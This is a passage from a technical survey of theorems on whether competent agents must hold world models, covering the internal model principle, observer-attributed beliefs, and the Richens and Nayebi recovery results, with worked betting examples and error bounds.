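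Unlike the three results Harwood cautioned about, this theorem constrains the inside of the regulator, because it fixes what the memory can distinguish. This is an information conclusion, and it leaves open how the memory stores that information. The repair robot could store the number of tests that indicated the boiler, which is 2, 1 or 0. An observer could convert that number into a probability, but the robot might never do so.

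### The internal model principle

A related result from control theory does apply to feedback, which is how a thermostat works. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in the 1970s. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states informally that a good controller contains a model of the process that generates the signals it has to track. More precisely, a controller that tracks its target perfectly, and continues to do so when the system's parameters change slightly, must use feedback and contain an internal model.

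Wonham's standard example is the integrator, a component that adds up errors over time. Suppose a house needs 4 kilowatts of heating to stay at 20°. A simple controller that supplies 2 kilowatts for each degree below 20° will settle at 18°, because it needs an error of two degrees to produce enough heat. Raising the response to 8 kilowatts per degree reduces the error to half a degree but never removes it. An integrator instead sets the heater according to the running total of the error. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the house settles, it settles at exactly 20°. A heater fixed at 4 kilowatts would work just as well until somebody opened a window and the house needed 5 kilowatts. The integrator's total would then climb until the error was zero again.

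The integrator contains a limited kind of model. Between disturbances the required heating stays constant, and when the error is zero, so does the integrator's total. The controller thus reproduces the rule that the outside signal follows, which in this case is to stay constant. To follow a signal that cycles regularly, a controller needs a component that can oscillate at the same frequency. None of this requires a model of the walls, the windows or the people in the house.

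Wonham also gives an abstract version that does not assume a linear system. Harwood explains it step by step in *The Internal Model Principle*. Consider the combined state of the controller and its environment, and suppose that it stays within a set of good states. Two further conditions apply:

- Feedback: while the combined state is good, the controller's next state depends only on its current state, because it has no error to respond to.
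- Detectability: an observer who watched only the controller's states for long enough could work out the combined state from which the system started.

Suppose that two good combined states shared a controller state. By the feedback condition, the controller would go through the same sequence of states from either starting point. Nobody watching the controller could tell the two apart, which contradicts detectability. Each good combined state therefore has its own controller state, and the controller changes in step with its environment.

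A commenter complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Harwood replied that this was about right, and that the substantive claim is that real controllers meet the conditions when they are controlling successfully. He also notes that the controller and the environment match trivially if both are described so coarsely that each has only one state. Two clocks set to the same time also meet the conditions, with either one as the controller, although neither affects the other.

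The philosopher Imran Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes this objection to both the principle and Conant and Ashby's theorem. He argues that their definitions of an internal model are so permissive that they cover systems that use no internal model, so the theorems provide no evidence that agents need one. In his view, a real model makes predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. The clocks fail this test because neither uses the other's time for anything.

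The principle improves on Conant and Ashby's theorem in one respect, which Harwood points out in *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025). It also concerns how the environment changes over time, whereas their theorem treats the environment as a series of independent random draws. The linear version comes closest of all these results to a mechanism conclusion, since the integrator's total sets the heater. But it applies only to perfect tracking that survives small changes, and the model it guarantees may be as simple as a constant. The abstract version supports an information conclusion, but under conditions that almost amount to assuming it. Wonham says the principle captures only a primitive kind of intelligence, and he leaves adaptation and learning for future work.

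### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple machines that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reconciles these machines with Conant and Ashby's slogan by changing what it means to have a model. It proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives new information.

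Their definition of success is simple. An observer chooses a set of good combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of that set is closed, meaning that once the combined state is inside, it never leaves. Call the closed part $C$. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

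$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y)\in C\,\}$$

These are the environment states that can occur together with $x$ in $C$. The beliefs only separate possible states from impossible ones, with no probabilities attached.

A thermostat illustrates this. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. After each step the thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on at 19° or below, switches it off at 21° or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the heater starts on at 20°, the room goes to 21°, back through 20° to 19°, and up to 20° again. The closed set contains four combinations: on at 19°, on at 20°, off at 20° and off at 21°. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19° or 20°, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20° or 21°.

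These beliefs also update consistently. A thermostat that is on and "believes" the room is at 19° or 20° should expect 20° or 21° after one step of heating. If it then reads 21°, it switches off, and its new belief, 20° or 21°, includes the true temperature. The new belief is less precise than the reading, which the theorem permits because an agent may forget details it does not need. The proof is short because a set of combined states is closed exactly when the beliefs it defines update consistently.

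The interpretation depends on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as good and which closed set to use. Observers who choose differently can attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. An observer can also interpret the agent as having a model of an imaginary environment, rather than the one it is in, if the agent could succeed there. The observer must also know the environment in advance, whereas Richens and colleagues recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent's choices.

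Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial. The theorem applies to a doorstop, but a doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, and they see little reason to take the interpretation seriously. A detective, at the other extreme, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, so an observer could expect the beliefs attributed to her to reflect what she knows about the case. Conant and Ashby had concluded that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice, since a designer can make a working doorstop without first building a model.

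Their theorem supports a broader as-if conclusion than the original theorem does. It covers agents that cannot see their whole environment and agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal maintaining its body temperature. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), had linked the control engineers' notion of a model to this kind of belief, but it required the controller to observe the system it controls completely. The newer theorem drops that requirement, but it applies only to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. It also has no measure of how trivial a model is, so it can't be used to tell whether a given system's model is closer to the doorstop's or the detective's.

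## World models derived from competence at many goals

The regulator theorems either define a model so loosely that even simple objects, such as doorstops, have one, or require exactly optimal decisions. Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that the agent does well at many goals instead of one, though it need not be perfect at any of them. An observer can then recover approximate transition probabilities from the agent's choices. These form a world model that is enough to simulate the environment and plan in it.

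### What the theorem states

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next step or at any time in the future. Longer goals combine several of these as sub-goals in a set order, and some goals can be met by any of several sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a series of actions that must all work, or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Finding the engineer counts as one sub-goal, even if it takes the robot many steps.

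The agent chooses its actions deterministically and may use the whole history so far. It has a failure rate of $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. This extends the regret from the corridor example to a whole family of goals. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training, or about whether its preferences are consistent.

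Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. An observer who can put goals to the agent and see its choices can then compute an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. If $P$ is 0.7, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 up to depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.068. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, gives an error of at most 0.065 if that rate holds up to depth 1,001. If an outcome is certain or impossible, the error bound is zero, and the observer can recover the probability exactly from any agent with a failure rate below 1.

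### Bets that reveal a probability

The proof works by making the agent bet on the results of its own actions. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn that probability without touching the door. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can step left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times, or it can step right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times. The robot has to return to the closed door after each push.

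The first step only indicates which bet the robot is taking and doesn't affect the door. Returning to the closed door doesn't affect the odds either, because some route always leads there and the goal sets no time limit. The robot's best chance of success therefore depends only on the number of openings in ten pushes, which follows a binomial distribution.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Optimal robot bets on | Robot with a failure rate of 0.5 bets on |
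|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More | More |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More | Either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most | Either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most | At most |

As the observer raises $k$, an optimal robot steps right when $k$ is 6 or less and left when $k$ is 7 or more. The switch happens at the median number of openings, which is always close to the number of pushes times the probability. Dividing 7 by the 10 pushes therefore estimates the probability as 0.7. The estimate is exactly right by luck, since a door that opened anywhere between about 65% and 74% of the time would produce the same switch.

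A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At $k=6$ the worse bet has a 0.35 chance of success, just over half the better bet's 0.65, so the robot may take either step. It may also take either step at $k=7$, but at $k=5$ and $k=8$ the gap is wide enough that it must take the better bet. The first switch to the left can therefore come at 6, 7 or 8. If it comes at 7, the observer can conclude only that the door opens between about 58% and 80% of the time.

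More pushes narrow the range again. With a hundred pushes, even the robot with a failure rate of 0.5 has to make its first switch between 68 and 72, because the number of openings is usually close to 70 and bets outside that range are too lopsided for it to get wrong. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. Including the initial step, ten pushes make a goal of depth 21 and a hundred make a goal of depth 201. The proof uses only these bets, one for each value of $k$, so the agent need not be competent at every goal of the same depth.

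The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened 5% of the time, ten pushes would most likely produce no openings, so an optimal robot would bet on "at most 0" and the observer would estimate the probability as zero. With ten pushes, the observer can't distinguish any probability below about 6.7% from zero, and distinguishing 1% from zero takes 69 pushes. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited goals need not have learned about unlikely transitions, which is a weakness if a safety engineer cares about one of those transitions.

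The bets also require the robot to be able to try again, so the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other. Any environment where things can break permanently violates this assumption, and so does Sokoban, where one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the Sokoban network, although that network is one of the better examples of a trained system with an internal plan.

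### One-step goals

The error bound is useless for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents with purely immediate goals need no world model in their sense, so this limit is not just a weakness of the proof. A robot that only ever has to open the door on the next step needs to know only whether pushing or pulling works more often, not whether the chances are 70% and 60% or 2% and 1%.

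The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same transition probabilities, and these can take any values. Every policy is then optimal for one-step goals, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value for any single transition probability.

The policy still carries some information. A robot that pushes whenever its goal is to open the door shows that pushing works at least as well as pulling. One-step competence reveals how actions compare, and the longer bets turn those comparisons into numbers by comparing the door with a known standard, the count $k$.

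### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience gathered by acting at random, with ten agents at each amount. Then they offered the agents bets, recovered the outcome probabilities from their choices, and compared these with the true probabilities.

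The bets were simpler than those in the proof. For the sticky door, the agent might choose between ten openings in a row and $k$ failures in a row. Ten openings have a probability of about 0.028, two failures 0.09 and three failures 0.027, so an optimal agent switches to the openings at $k=3$. The observer then solves for the opening probability that would make the two sequences equally likely at $k=2.5$, which gives 0.72.

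The average errors, over all transitions and all ten agents, included these:

| Longest goal | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error throughout. Longer goals also reduced it, but hardly at all beyond depth 50. Richens and colleagues also measured how deep the goals could get before an agent's average regret passed 4%. The error fell roughly as the inverse square root of that depth, as in the theorem.

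None of the agents met the theorem's premise, because at every depth each had some goals on which its regret was 1, the worst possible. When a goal involves a long run of the same outcome, a small error in the agent's beliefs can push its regret close to 1. Suppose an agent believes a door opens 72% of the time instead of 70%, and has to choose between a hundred openings in a row and 26 failures in a row. It picks the openings, which are about eighty times less likely than the failures, so an error of two percentage points gives it a regret of nearly 0.99. The method still worked for agents with low regret on average, which is encouraging because a guarantee that covers every goal is probably out of reach for any real system.

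The test agents, described in the appendix, were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience, planned with those estimates, and chose between bets by calculating which side was more likely under its own model. The observer's algorithm received only the choices, so the experiment shows that an observer can reconstruct an agent's model from its behaviour. But because the researchers built the agents to have models, the experiment is no evidence that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

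The design probably also explains why longer goals stopped helping. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Once the bets are long enough to measure the agent's beliefs accurately, the remaining error comes from the beliefs themselves. The obvious next experiment would be to offer the same bets to a network trained by trial and error to follow goals of this kind. Several research groups have already built such networks.

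### Causal models from robustness

A robot that knows how its environment normally behaves may still fail when someone changes it. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of such changes, which they call distributional shifts, must have learned an approximate causal model. This is a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it predicts what will happen if someone intervenes to set a variable.

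*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* treats the result as part of the selection theorems programme and begins with the intuition behind it. An agent that keeps control of an outcome despite disturbances must know how the outcome's immediate causes affect it. If those causes can also be disturbed, the agent must know what affects them, and so on for the causes of those causes.

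The proof again uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. The probabilities in this example come from a worked example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). A doctor scores a point for guessing correctly whether a patient has a fever. If everyone receives a certain drug, 70% of patients have no fever, so she guesses "no fever". Suppose instead that only a fraction $q$ of the patients received the drug and the rest sat in a hot bath until they had a fever. The share without a fever is then $0.7q$, which falls below one half when $q$ falls below $5/7$, so she should change her guess there. An observer who sees her switch at that point can divide 0.5 by $5/7$ to recover the 0.7.

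The observer repeats this with patients who were kept off the drug and finds that 10% of them have no fever. Since somebody else decided who got the drug, the difference between 70% and 10% is due to the drug and not to the kinds of people who choose to take it.

If the doctor is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to her regret, and the weakest causal links may drop out of the diagram. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average, and so never affects the best decision. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these shifts.

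The premises are demanding because the agent has to cope with forced changes to every variable in the environment, and with every random mixture of such changes. The agent is also given a description of the change. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the task easier, since an agent that can adapt without the description could always ignore it, so any knowledge needed with the description is also needed without it. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers the doctor guessing whether a patient has a fever but not treating the fever.

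Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed that restriction, so their result covers agents that change their surroundings, such as a factory robot that transforms the products it handles. They apply it to sequences of decisions under partial observability, and identify conditions under which one robust agent's policy reveals enough to work out the best policies for the other agents. In their shorter paper, the observer must already know the utility function and which variables are most closely connected to the decision, and the agent's policies must be exactly optimal. The algorithm leaves out the probabilities for variables that the decision directly affects, so the factory robot's policy would reveal how the rest of the plant works but not the immediate effects of the robot's own movements.

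Richens and colleagues compared the two theorems and pointed out that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always change in the same step. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can plan for any goal that involves either, without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only if someone might change one of them directly, for example by holding a match to the thermometer.

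Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, point out that in the results on goals, on shifts and on shifts with mediation, the agent receives an explicit label for its task or its environment, and the observer extracts the model by changing the label and watching how the policy changes. An agent that has to work out which environment it is in must instead keep that knowledge in memory.

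### Competence at fewer goals

Real agents are good at some tasks and bad at others. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for such agents. An action is "afforded" in a state if it reliably has its intended result there. For example, picking up a block is afforded when a robot's gripper is next to the block, but not when the gripper is across the room. An agent that is competent at tasks built from afforded actions encodes the transition probabilities for those actions, but the theorem gives no guarantee about other actions.

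Their version also allows the agent to fail badly on some tasks. Suppose its chance of success falls more than 10 percentage points short of the best on fewer than 5% of tasks of depth 100. Then there is at most a 3% probability that the recovered value for an afforded transition is off by more than about 0.105. This condition is much closer to how people measure real systems than a limit that holds for every goal.

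However, the proof assumes that failing one task makes the agent no more likely to fail another, but a single false belief can cause many failures. A robot that thinks the sticky door opens half the time will take the wrong side of every hundred-push bet from $k=50$ to $k=69$. An observer who treated those twenty mistakes as independent would be far too confident in the recovered number.

Khetarpal and colleagues also used a language model to plan block arrangements in a simulator. With three blocks, a search that considered only the actions the language model judged afforded found rewarding plans after 2.75 simulations on average, while one that considered every action found none in four. This supports using partial models for planning, but it does not test the theorem, because the researchers did not extract a model from a competent agent's choices.

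At the far end is an agent with a single goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated exactly how much its policy reveals. They consider an agent that sees the state, follows a fixed rule with one action per state, and maximises a reward that depends on the states it visits. If the environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, learning which policy is optimal provides

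$$n\log_2 m$$

bits of information about the environment. The formula holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and for discounted, finite and long-run average rewards alike.

The argument uses a symmetry: in any environment, if one action is the best in some state, swapping its effects with another action's makes that other action the best there. So every policy is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, as long as the observer begins with no reason to favour one action's label over another's. With $m$ actions in each of $n$ states there are $m^n$ policies, so learning which one is optimal rules out all but one part in $m^n$ of the possible environments. Ties between policies don't affect the count, since they require exact coincidences among the probabilities.

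An environment the size of the one in the experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has about 95 trillion policies, and the formula gives 46 bits. It can have up to 1,900 independent transition probabilities, which works out to about a fortieth of a bit for each. The ten-push bets sort each probability into one of eleven classes, which can provide up to 3.5 bits per transition, or roughly 6,600 bits in all. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task and carry less than a hundredth of the information that the bets could extract from an agent competent at many. The single-task agent's information identifies the best action in each state, which again is a set of comparisons.

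### Is there a model-free path?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They are responding to an old argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations. Model-free methods are appealing partly because accurate models of real environments are very hard to learn. But if every general agent must have learned such a model anyway, avoiding an explicit one saves less effort than it seems to.

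But "model-free" usually describes how engineers build a system, as it did for the Sokoban network, and the theorem doesn't restrict how systems are built. It rules out a policy that passes all the bets but lacks the information needed to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Engineers could train a general agent by pure trial and error, provided that the training somehow puts that information into the policy. Richens and colleagues recommend explicitly model-based designs, partly because these learn from less data. That may be good advice, but it depends on the resources each approach requires, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem also doesn't settle whether the agent uses the information as a model.

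The result also depends heavily on how generality is defined. Asking an agent to bet on whether a door will open more than six times in ten is close to asking it how often the door opens. Harwood and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural and regard success at it as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. If they are right, the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, which is what Shimi worried about.

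A reasonable defence of the bets is that they are built from ordinary ingredients, such as reaching a place, doing something there and choosing between two courses of action, and that an agent able to follow arbitrary instructions would have to handle them. Richens and colleagues also expect that many other sets of tasks would give the same result, and the bets in their experiment already differ from those in the proof. But nobody has yet shown that the tasks people give to AI systems form such a set. Until someone does, the theorem applies only to agents that are competent at the bets in the proof, and a useful assistant might not be.

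Another gap is that the bets don't let the agent investigate before it commits. The robot's first step commits it, so it must already know whatever it needs to know about the door. Many long tasks do allow investigation. A robot sent to repair an unfamiliar machine can press a few buttons and see what happens before deciding what to do. An agent that was good at investigating could do well at such tasks while starting with little knowledge of the particular environment. Richens and colleagues expect that agents will need to learn some things on the job wherever the environment is too complicated to model beforehand. Brooks's slogan still applies to agents that can look at their environment instead of remembering it.

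As a safety application, Richens and colleagues propose extracting a world model from a capable agent and using it to check plans in domains that people cannot model themselves. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it would work even for a system whose internals are secret. But it assumes that the agent is competent, which is difficult to establish. To confirm that the robot wins its bets about the door as often as it should, someone has to watch the door open and close many times, which would already tell them how often it opens. The extracted model would be most valuable for actions that are too costly or dangerous to try, but nobody can measure the failure rates of those actions directly. An auditor would have to assume that an agent that is competent on the transitions people can test is also competent on the ones they can't.

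## Random policies, hidden states and memory

The recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that never randomise, always see the true state and stay below a set failure rate on every goal up to some depth. Few trained agents meet any of these conditions. Three papers from 2026 relax them, and two of the papers address both what an agent has to remember and what an observer can work out from its choices.

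### Agents that randomise

Suppose the robot again bets on whether a sticky door, which opens on 70% of pushes, will open at most $k$ times in ten pushes or more than $k$ times, but now chooses each bet by tossing a fair coin. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so the robot wins half the time whatever the door does. Even a perfect robot wins at most 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate never exceeds one half, even though its choices contain no information about the door.

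Cifuentes therefore extends the theorem to random policies only for failure rates below one half. A deterministic agent cannot hedge in this way, which is why the original theorem could apply to an agent with a failure rate of 0.9.

When the failure rate is below one half, the observer looks at how likely the robot is to take each bet. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot takes the wrong bet at most 22% of the time at $k=6$ and 26% of the time at $k=7$. It still favours "more" up to 6 and "at most" from 7 onwards, so the observer finds the same switch as before. But the guarantee is weaker, with an error bound at depth 101 of about 0.11, compared with 0.068 for a deterministic agent. The bound rises to 0.17 at a failure rate of 0.4 and grows without limit as the rate approaches one half.

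For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also uses a smaller set of goals. A bet on at most six openings in ten pushes is won by any of 848 sequences of results. He replaces such bets with a choice between two specific sequences, such as a hundred openings in a row or $r$ failures in a row. Richens and colleagues had used similar bets in their experiment. Each extra failure makes the second sequence only 0.3 times as likely, so the two sequences are close in probability for very few values of $r$, and an imperfect agent has few close bets to get wrong. With the counting bets, the number of close bets grows with the square root of the number of pushes. Going from 100 pushes to 10,000 therefore cuts the error about fiftyfold with the new bets and tenfold with the old ones.

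These goals are simpler to state but no easier to check. A run of a hundred openings happens about three times in ten quadrillion attempts, so nobody could measure an agent's success rate on it, and ordinary training would never reward it.

### Goals the agent cannot check

Cifuentes proves that the same error bound holds even if the robot's camera often fails or the robot has no camera. His proof uses a robot that places its bet and then moves at random forever. Because the goal has no deadline, the robot will eventually reach the door and push it ten times. It therefore does as well as a robot that steers carefully, and success again depends only on the first choice.

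This result is strange because a blind robot may never find out where it is or whether it has won. It holds because the goals refer to true states, so the door has to open whether or not the robot can tell. The robot's knowledge would have to come from something other than its own senses. For example, a trainer who can see the door could keep the robots that win their bets, and an observer could then recover the 70% from robots that had never seen the door move.

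If the goals referred to observations instead, the conclusion could fail. When every state looks the same, all policies do equally well at such goals, so an observer can learn nothing about the door from an agent's choices. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover in less extreme cases. He also warns that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

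Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* addresses the case that Cifuentes set aside. It proves that if the environment restarts from time to time, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations. The restarts let an observer recreate a history and question the agent repeatedly from the same point.

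### From worst-case to average regret

None of the agents that Richens and colleagues tested met their theorem's worst-case premise. Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average over a specified set of bets. His results depend on a short lemma, the relation between regret and wrong choices used in the corridor example.

Let the better of two bets succeed with probability $u$ and the worse with probability $v$, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent takes the worse one. The agent then succeeds with probability

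$$V = (1-w)u + wv = u - w(u-v)$$

The best achievable is $u$, so the regret is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{u} = w\,\frac{u-v}{u}$$

If exactly one of the bets must win, one can write $u = \tfrac12 + m$ and $v = \tfrac12 - m$, where the margin $m$ measures how far the bet is from a coin toss. The formula becomes

$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Suppose the regret is 3%. If the better bet wins 80% of the time, the fraction is 0.75 and the agent takes the wrong bet 4% of the time. With the same regret, the agent can take the wrong bet 16.5% of the time if the better bet wins 55% of the time, and 76% of the time if the better bet wins 51% of the time.

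Most of this still holds when regret is averaged over many bets. If the average is 3% and half of the bets are at least as lopsided as 80 to 20, the agent takes the wrong side of those lopsided bets at most 8% of the time on average. When the agent sees the true state, Nayebi can again recover the transition probabilities from its bets, with an average error that depends on the number of pushes and the average regret.

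The weaker premise weakens the result in two ways. In the original theorem, deeper goals could make up for a high failure rate. With average regret they can do so only partly, because an agent may be completely wrong about 3% of the transitions and still have an average regret of about 3% at every depth. The conclusion also covers only the average error, so the error on any one transition could be large.

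Nayebi also shows that some knowledge about cause and effect is unattainable however well the agent bets. Suppose a machine has a red and a blue button, and each lights a lamp half the time. In one version, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lamp will light, whichever button someone presses. In the other, the toss decides which button works. If someone presses red and the lamp lights, blue would also have lit it in the first version but not in the second. Yet the chances for each button are the same in both, so no one can tell the two versions apart by betting on what will happen.

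### Belief states and predictive states

The original proof fails when states are hidden, because an agent that can't see which state it is in faces a mixture of possible states, and different environments can produce the same mixture. Nayebi solves this by asking about future observations instead, which requires a way to describe the information in an agent's history.

The traditional description is the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives the standard update after action $a$ and observation $o$:

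$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s',a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Here $T$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. The sum is the probability of $s'$ given the old beliefs and the action, and multiplying it by $O$ gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely. Keeping the exact belief state is often impractical, and *Belief Memory* (2026) treats an agent's external store of past information as a workable approximation to it.

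For example, a door might be loose, opening on 90% of pushes, or stiff, opening on 30%. Both kinds look the same and swing shut after each push. If the robot starts with a 50% belief that the door is loose, that belief rises to 75% if the first push opens the door and drops to 12.5% if it doesn't.

A predictive state describes the same history using the probabilities of things the agent could observe. In this example, the only number needed is the chance that the next push will open the door, which is 75% after an opening and 37.5% after a failure. Singh, James and Rudary (2004) proved in *Predictive State Representations* that some systems with a finite predictive state cannot be described with finitely many hidden states.

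Predictive states can also leave out distinctions that belief states keep. If loose doors had either brass or steel hinges, and the metal affected nothing the robot could ever observe, a belief state would still assign a probability to each metal. Even perfect performance would not require the robot to track the metal, so Nayebi's theorems concern predictive states.

### One bet or many

In Nayebi's setting, a test consists of a fixed series of actions and a set of possible observations. The agent bets on whether the observations will fall in that set, and the environment then carries out the actions. Low average regret implies that the agent usually bets on the more likely outcome when the odds are far from even.

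This does not reveal the odds themselves. Suppose a lamp behind a shutter will either stay lit forever or stay dark forever, and a single past event has already decided which. One robot's evidence makes "lit" 60% likely, and another's makes it 90% likely. Every test that isn't already certain or impossible depends only on whether the lamp is lit, and both robots always bet that it is. Repeating the test doesn't help, because all future observations depend on the same past event. Repetition helped with the sticky door because each push gave a fresh result, so the robot could bet on the count.

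Nayebi recovers the probability by offering the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the door of uncertain type has opened twice in a row, and the next push will open it with probability 0.84. The robot chooses between the door and each of ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal robot prefers the door to the eight lotteries with chances below 0.84, so the observer estimates the probability as 0.8.

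Imperfect agents make this harder than it looks. A robot that acted as though the probability were 0.74 would choose wrongly only against lotteries between 0.74 and 0.84, and each mistake would cost it at most 0.10. Averaged over lotteries spread evenly from 0 to 1, the loss is $0.10^2/2$, or half a percentage point. In general, with $K$ lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the average squared error of the estimate is at most

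$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

With ten lotteries and a regret of 1%, this allows a typical error of up to 0.15. Adding more lotteries would barely reduce this, because the first term alone allows an error of 0.14. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 would require a regret of no more than about 0.125%.

The observer has to repeat the procedure for every test and every history. Nayebi shows that the observer can also recover the rules that update the predictive state after each action and observation, provided that those rules are linear and the observer can recreate enough different histories.

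### What the agent has to remember

The same lemma leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose one robot has seen the door open twice and another has seen it fail twice. Both now see a closed door. The next push opens it with probability 0.84 in the first case and 0.312 in the second, so the first robot should bet that it will open and the second that it won't.

If an agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet on "open" with the same probability in both. Whatever that probability is, the chances of a wrong bet in the two cases add up to one. Such an agent does best by always betting on "open", which gives it no regret after two openings and a regret of about 55% after two failures. Its average regret over the two histories is 27%, so any agent with a lower average must remember something about what happened.

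Nayebi's general version considers random pairs of histories with the same last observation, along with a random test. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent's memory merges the two histories although the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least $\gamma$. Then

$$\bar\delta \ge q\,\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

An agent with a regret of 3% can therefore make such a merger at most 8% of the time when the odds are at least 80 to 20. Wentworth's theorem about memory, by contrast, applies only to exactly optimal decisions.

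"Memory" here means any summary of the past that, together with the agent's goal, determines its choices. A complete transcript would qualify, and an agent that rereads its transcript before each decision needs no separate store of beliefs.

Besides a result on modularity, Nayebi draws two corollaries, the first of which concerns changed conditions. Suppose a mechanic sometimes oils the door overnight, and the robot sees the mechanic arrive but can't see any change in the door. If the oil turns a confident bet on "shut" into a confident bet on "open", a robot with low regret must usually remember the visit. Nayebi compares such memories to emotions, which in animals last for a while and influence many kinds of behaviour at once. But the proof only applies the memory theorem to pairs of histories from different conditions. It doesn't show that the agent has one lasting variable for its condition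 that affects its behaviour in general. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Nayebi also suggests that capable agents may be conscious, but says he has no proof of this.

The second corollary is that two agents' memories must match up to relabelling. For example, one robot might store the number of openings in two pushes as 0, 1 or 2, while another stores "stiff", "unsure" or "loose", with each number matching one word. The corollary assumes that both agents' regret shrinks to zero on the same tests, and that these tests cover every difference between histories that calls for opposite confident bets. It also assumes that both memories are minimal, meaning that each separates two histories only if they differ in some confident bet.

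Nayebi's post leaves out minimality, and without it the claim is false. A robot that also remembers the order of the results can perform just as well, and its memory can be translated into the other robot's but not back. The post concludes that robots competent at human tasks will have representations that correspond one-to-one with human ones. That would be true only if neither people nor robots remembered anything unnecessary. In the comments, Nayebi pointed to a later paper that gives conditions on the layers of two networks under which their individual units align, up to reordering and rescaling.

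### Environments that need different actions

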